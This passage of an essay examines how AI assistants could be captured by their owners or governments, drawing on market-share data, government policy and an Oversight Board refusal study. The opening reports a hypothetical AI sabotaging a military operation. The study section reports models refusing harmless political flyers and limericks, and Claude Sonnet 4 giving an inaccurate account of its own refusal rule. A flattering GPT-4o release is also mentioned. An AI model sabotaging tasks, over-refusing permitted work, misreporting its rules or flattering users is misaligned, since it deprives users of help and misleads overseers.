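Not every refusal would be wise. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, an AI with an admirable character decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then accuses the AI's maker of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply obeys. Carlsmith adds that even a boycott would give AIs serious power if they did most of the work, because they could shut down an institution by stopping.

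Anthropic's compromise allows Claude to refuse to help but not to resist correction, so the company can still fix its errors. This depends heavily on what counts as "legitimate" correction. Claude might recognize that something was wrong if armed men stormed the building and ordered a retraining, but illegitimate control is more likely to come through a properly signed board decision or a condition in a government contract. Even if Claude declined to write the new training examples, the company could retrain it on examples written by another model.

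## Few providers, worldwide reach and the check that rivals provide

If neither the staff nor the assistant stops an owner from slanting the assistant's answers, users can still ask a competitor's assistant. Chinese pupils in 2008 could not choose a different politics textbook. But their government controlled schoolbooks only within its borders, and pupils in Seoul or Singapore learned from other books.

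A few AI companies answer questions in almost every country at once, though none of them controls everything that people in any one country read. Competition limits what a captured company can do with that reach if at least one competitor doesn't share its slant, some users compare answers, and no single authority can make all the companies change.

### Market shares in late 2026

ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to about 1.2 billion in November (Anton, *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude*, 2026). Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). The weekly and monthly figures are not comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month counts fully toward the monthly total. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reports that ChatGPT reached 1 billion monthly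 users in June, about ten weeks before Gemini. ChatGPT's weekly figure may also be too high, because OpenAI may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

Market shares avoid some of these problems. The web figures below come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. The app figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower, as reported by 林.

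| Assistant | Share of web visits, October 2026 | Share of the app market, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | under 5% |
| Grok | 1.9% | under 5% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | under 5% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7% | under 5% |

EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a third, much higher estimate of ChatGPT's share, based on all web and app sessions on six chatbots in September. ChatGPT's share therefore ranges from just under half of the market to more than four fifths, depending on what analysts count.

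Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. For web visits it gives:

*56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,970*

A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A score of 3,970 is equivalent to about two and a half companies of equal size sharing the market. The true worldwide figure is lower because Momentic leaves out Meta AI and the large Chinese assistants Doubao, Ernie and Qwen.

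The same few assistants lead almost everywhere. ChatGPT came first in 16 of the 18 countries outside the United States for which Momentic gives figures, with 68% of visits in the United Kingdom and 64% in India. Gemini narrowly led in Italy, and DeepSeek led in China among the assistants counted. Only 19.5% of visits to ChatGPT's website came from the United States, whereas no ministry of education ever had most of its readers abroad. India already has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

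These shares can change quickly. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 79% in May 2025 to 54% a year later, mainly because Gemini and Claude attracted more use. ChatGPT kept about as much use as before, and its website drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits every month from July 2025 to October 2026. The figures show that people will try a competitor, but not that they will abandon an assistant they have come to distrust.

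### Whether people ask a second assistant

Many people have used more than one assistant. In a February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of adults use any chatbot. The shares for individual chatbots add up to 116%, so the average user has used about 2.3 of them.

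Some people use two assistants for the same kind of task. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes a survey in which 70% of respondents used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini. At least 30% must have used both, because the two groups add up to 130%. But someone who practises Spanish with one assistant and reads about the Reformation with the other has not compared their answers. Many also didn't choose their second assistant very deliberately. Gemini use was 73% among users of Android phones, where Google can build it in, and 49% among iPhone users.

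Website data suggest that most people use only one AI assistant. Aigazine reports that 68% of ChatGPT's users visit no competing AI site, although the figure comes from an aggregator and would not count people who use competitors only through their apps. People also rarely check an assistant's sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* summarizes a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, but only 4% of active users regularly clicked through to the sources.

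People can also compare ChatGPT's answers with Google's. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), though OpenAI has not explained the comparison. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the two companies' users. So most people who use ChatGPT also see Google's results, often with an AI summary at the top. If they happen to ask both about the same thing, they get a competitor's answer without any effort.

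How much this protects an individual user depends on two numbers multiplied together:

*share of slanted answers that a competitor contradicts = share the user checks × chance that the competitor lacks the slant*

If a user checks 5% of answers with a competing assistant, and that assistant lacks the slant 80% of the time, it contradicts only 4% of the slanted answers. Even if it never shared the slant, the figure would rise only to 5%.

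A few careful users can still protect everyone else. A shop that charges everybody the same price must keep it low enough for customers who compare prices, and those who never compare also benefit. Similarly, one journalist who puts the same question to six assistants can embarrass the company whose answer stands out. This worked with Grok because its answers on X were public. It would work less well if an assistant gave careful users better answers than it gave trusting ones, as a shop might offer discounts only to people who ask. There is no sign that any provider does this, but personalization would make it possible.

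### What makes competing assistants alike

A second opinion is worth little if it repeats the first, and the large providers train their models on much of the same text from the open web. Assistants now write more and more of that text, so each new model may also learn from its competitors' answers.

Providers can also copy each other directly. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model to reproduce the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The second model learns facts this way, but it may also learn what the first one emphasizes, which questions it treats as delicate and how it declines to answer them. A slant in the first model could therefore appear in a competitor's product without anyone there wanting it.

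Governments may have affected several companies' models by influencing the text used to train them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study, published in Nature in May 2026, of American models trained partly on foreign-language text that governments had influenced. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines "democracy". The researchers found no evidence that governments had meant to influence chatbots, but state control of newspapers, though aimed at human readers, may have been enough to do so.

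Similarity between models can help someone looking for capture. The Swedish researchers could see how unusual Grok was on migration and gender partly because the other five models agreed fairly well. Competitors with similar values can therefore expose a change at one company, as long as they haven't changed in the same way. To detect a slant that all of them share, an outsider needs some other standard, such as an encyclopedia, a foreign model or an expert.

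### Protest flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) contains the most detailed evidence on whether one country's speech limits reach readers elsewhere. Meta set up the board to review its decisions about what people may post, and an independent trust funds it. Meta had no part in the study, which included one of its models.

In March 2026 the board tested ten models from six companies with requests about ten places. It chose five where the authorities enforce laws against criticizing them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where such laws don't exist or go unused (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it named four targets: an office, a person, an institution and the government as a whole. Two of its seven questions asked for critical material, either a protest flyer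 or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two concerned violence. The board sent each request five times, in English, through an API and from an Australian internet address.

The study received 13,524 answers. Models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowance for differences among models, places and targets, the estimated odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The interval is wide, probably because the study covered only ten places, but it lies well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

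The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Oversight Board's breakdown for Taiwan matches this table only if the labels for the Google and DeepSeek models have been swapped. The replies the Board quotes, including several refusals by Gemini 3 Pro, support the figures in this table.

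Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it sometimes said it applied the same rule to every political figure "regardless of country". Its own flyers show that it did not, so anyone who relied on its explanation would have misunderstood the policy.

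The Oversight Board concludes that models are extending restrictive speech rules into free countries. Its example is people in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China and can't get help with a flyer. The test doesn't quite match that example because its flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably suppose that a user asking about Thailand was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. An API does not normally tell the model where a request comes from, so sending it from an Australian address would not have corrected this impression. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, as one would expect if concern for the user's safety explained part of the difference.

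The opinions also show concern for safety. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive places. But some models also refused to write limericks for someone to read to friends in Melbourne, which would endanger nobody. Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticizing the government is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps models learn that a subject is delicate from the way people write about it.

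The board could not determine the cause, and it found no evidence that a government had asked any company for these refusals. The refusals may not be capture, but they still affect people whom the restrictive laws do not cover. Social media companies often deal with such laws by blocking a post only in the country that forbids it. A provider could also restrict an assistant by country, using the software around the model, but a reluctance trained into the weights is present wherever the model is used.

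Competition works well against refusals because the user knows at once that something is missing and can try another model. In March 2026, the user could have got the flyer from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. One-sided answers are harder to notice. When the board asked for opinions about China's leaders and institutions, DeepSeek-V3 answered favourably all 60 times, while Grok 4 Fast did so about once in 60. Someone who asked both would learn a good deal about both, but someone who read only one answer would have little reason to ask again.

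### One government and most of the providers

Chinese law requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Users there can switch among assistants from several competing domestic companies, but all the assistants have to avoid the same subjects, so the result is close to the old textbook monopoly.

The United States has far less control over what its companies' assistants may write, but those companies serve a much larger part of the world. Six of the seven assistants in Momentic's count belong to American companies and together receive about 96% of the visits. The count leaves out the big Chinese assistants, which would lower that share. Even so, in much of the world, a user who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude still relies on a company under American law.

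In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma these models should avoid. It covers only what the government buys, so a company could comply by making a separate version for government customers. Whether it does so depends on the cost. A separate system prompt costs almost nothing, but separate post-training has to be repeated and tested for every new model, so a company might find it easier to train one model that satisfies the government and give it to everybody.

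Regulators can also put pressure on the public versions. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured.

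A rule against secret distortion could protect users from capture. It could also make capture easier, because an official has to decide which answers are distorted, and that official works for a government with its own opinions. The executive order has the same problem, though it lets suppliers meet part of its requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, which would help outsiders if the agencies published them. If McMullan and Frazier are right that the First Amendment would defeat most laws dictating an assistant's values, it offers some protection, but companies may give in before anyone goes to court. Apple reportedly changed its training instructions about Trump's supporters even though no law required it.

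Pressure on all companies at once also prevents people from detecting a captured company by comparing its assistant with others. If every American assistant changed in the same way in the same month, each would still look normal beside the others. People in other countries would have even less say than Americans, since they use these assistants but can't vote for the government that regulates the companies.

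Transparency about government demands would help. Meta, Google and X already report governments' requests to remove posts or search results. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to later updates, and to tell users when a legal restriction or informal pressure has influenced an answer. Companies could disclose the requests in a regular report. Telling users is harder when the influence came through training, because the company may not know which answers it affected.

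### Open-weight models as copies nobody can recall

An open-weight model is the closest equivalent to a printed edition, because the company that made it can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. If every provider altered its assistant on the same day, the downloaded models would still answer as they had the day before, and outsiders could use them, instead of the other assistants, as an unchanged point of comparison.

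In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. That matters to a company that wants the most capable programming assistant, but much less to someone asking about the Seattle General Strike. A bigger obstacle is the computer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and at one byte each they need:

*671 billion × 1 byte = 671 gigabytes of memory*

Storing the weights less precisely can halve the memory needed, though it reduces quality somewhat, but an ordinary laptop has only about 16 gigabytes. A university, newspaper or large library could buy or rent a suitable server. A small model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fits into 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, but it contains much less knowledge and makes more mistakes.

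Most people who use open models rely on a copy that a hosting company can alter, and outside monitors have found many unexplained changes on such services. On DeepSeek's own website, as with ChatGPT, the company decides which version of the model users get.

A downloaded copy of a model is useful even if few people have one. Historians needed only a few surviving copies of Volume V to know what the Soviet encyclopedia had printed about Beria. Three of the ten models in the Oversight Board's study have open weights, so a researcher who keeps them can ask for the same limericks in 2036. The two Gemini models were preview versions, which Google may have withdrawn long before then.

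Open weights do not guarantee balance, however. DeepSeek-V3 has open weights, but its answers about China's leaders were favourable, and every faithful copy will keep producing such answers. The maker also can't correct an honest mistake in copies that people already have, just as the Soviet publisher couldn't paste new pages into its subscribers' books. Anyone can retrain a copy to add a slant and pass it on under a similar name, and only people who checked its hash would detect the change. An old copy also needs a search engine to answer questions about recent events, so those answers again depend on something that somebody else can change.

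### One assistant changed slightly, one textbook changed heavily

Suppose a government rewrites its politics textbook as thoroughly as China did, and 10 million pupils study it for three years. Their opinions move by 0.15 of a standard deviation, the middle of the range in the Chinese study. Meanwhile, a dominant assistant with 1.2 billion users acquires a slight slant on the same subject. If 5% of its users ask about the subject, and their opinions move by a lasting 0.02 of a standard deviation, the totals are:

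*textbook: 10 million × 0.15 = 1.5 million*

*assistant: 1.2 billion × 5% × 0.02 = 1.2 million*

The totals are close, although the assistant moves each person less than a seventh as far. The assistant's figures are invented, and nobody has measured the lasting effect of such a slight slant in ordinary use. If that effect were 0.002, the textbook would have more than ten times as much influence as the assistant. If the effect stayed at its original value but half of the users asked about the subject, the assistant would have eight times as much influence as the textbook.

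The totals also count a small change in many people the same as a large change in a few, though for some purposes the two aren't equal. The 10 million pupils live in one country, will vote in the same elections for decades and have all learned the same account. The assistant's 60 million affected users are spread over the world and may be too few in any one country to matter. A government that wants loyal citizens would get more from the textbook, while a company that wants lighter regulation everywhere might prefer the assistant, because no textbook has readers in all those countries.

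Pupils can't easily avoid their textbook, but they know who wrote it, and their parents can contradict it, especially if it has been heavily rewritten. Users of an AI assistant can leave for a rival within a minute and lose little except their conversation history. But a slant gives them a reason to leave only if they notice it, and they may never notice a slight one. A heavy slant would drive more of them away, so competition restrains an owner who recklessly makes heavy changes much more than one who patiently makes slight ones.

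Once somebody decides a correction is needed, a provider can fix an AI assistant faster than a publisher can fix a textbook. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, which returned every user to the older one. China took six years to bring its new textbooks into nearly all its provinces, and correcting them could take another six. A provider that stores conversations could also find the people who received slanted answers and send each a correction, which no textbook publisher could do. There is no sign that any provider has tried this.

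But someone repairing a textbook can start by reading it, while a new owner of the assistant would first have to discover the slant and trace its cause. By then, the assistant's answers might already be in its competitors' training data.
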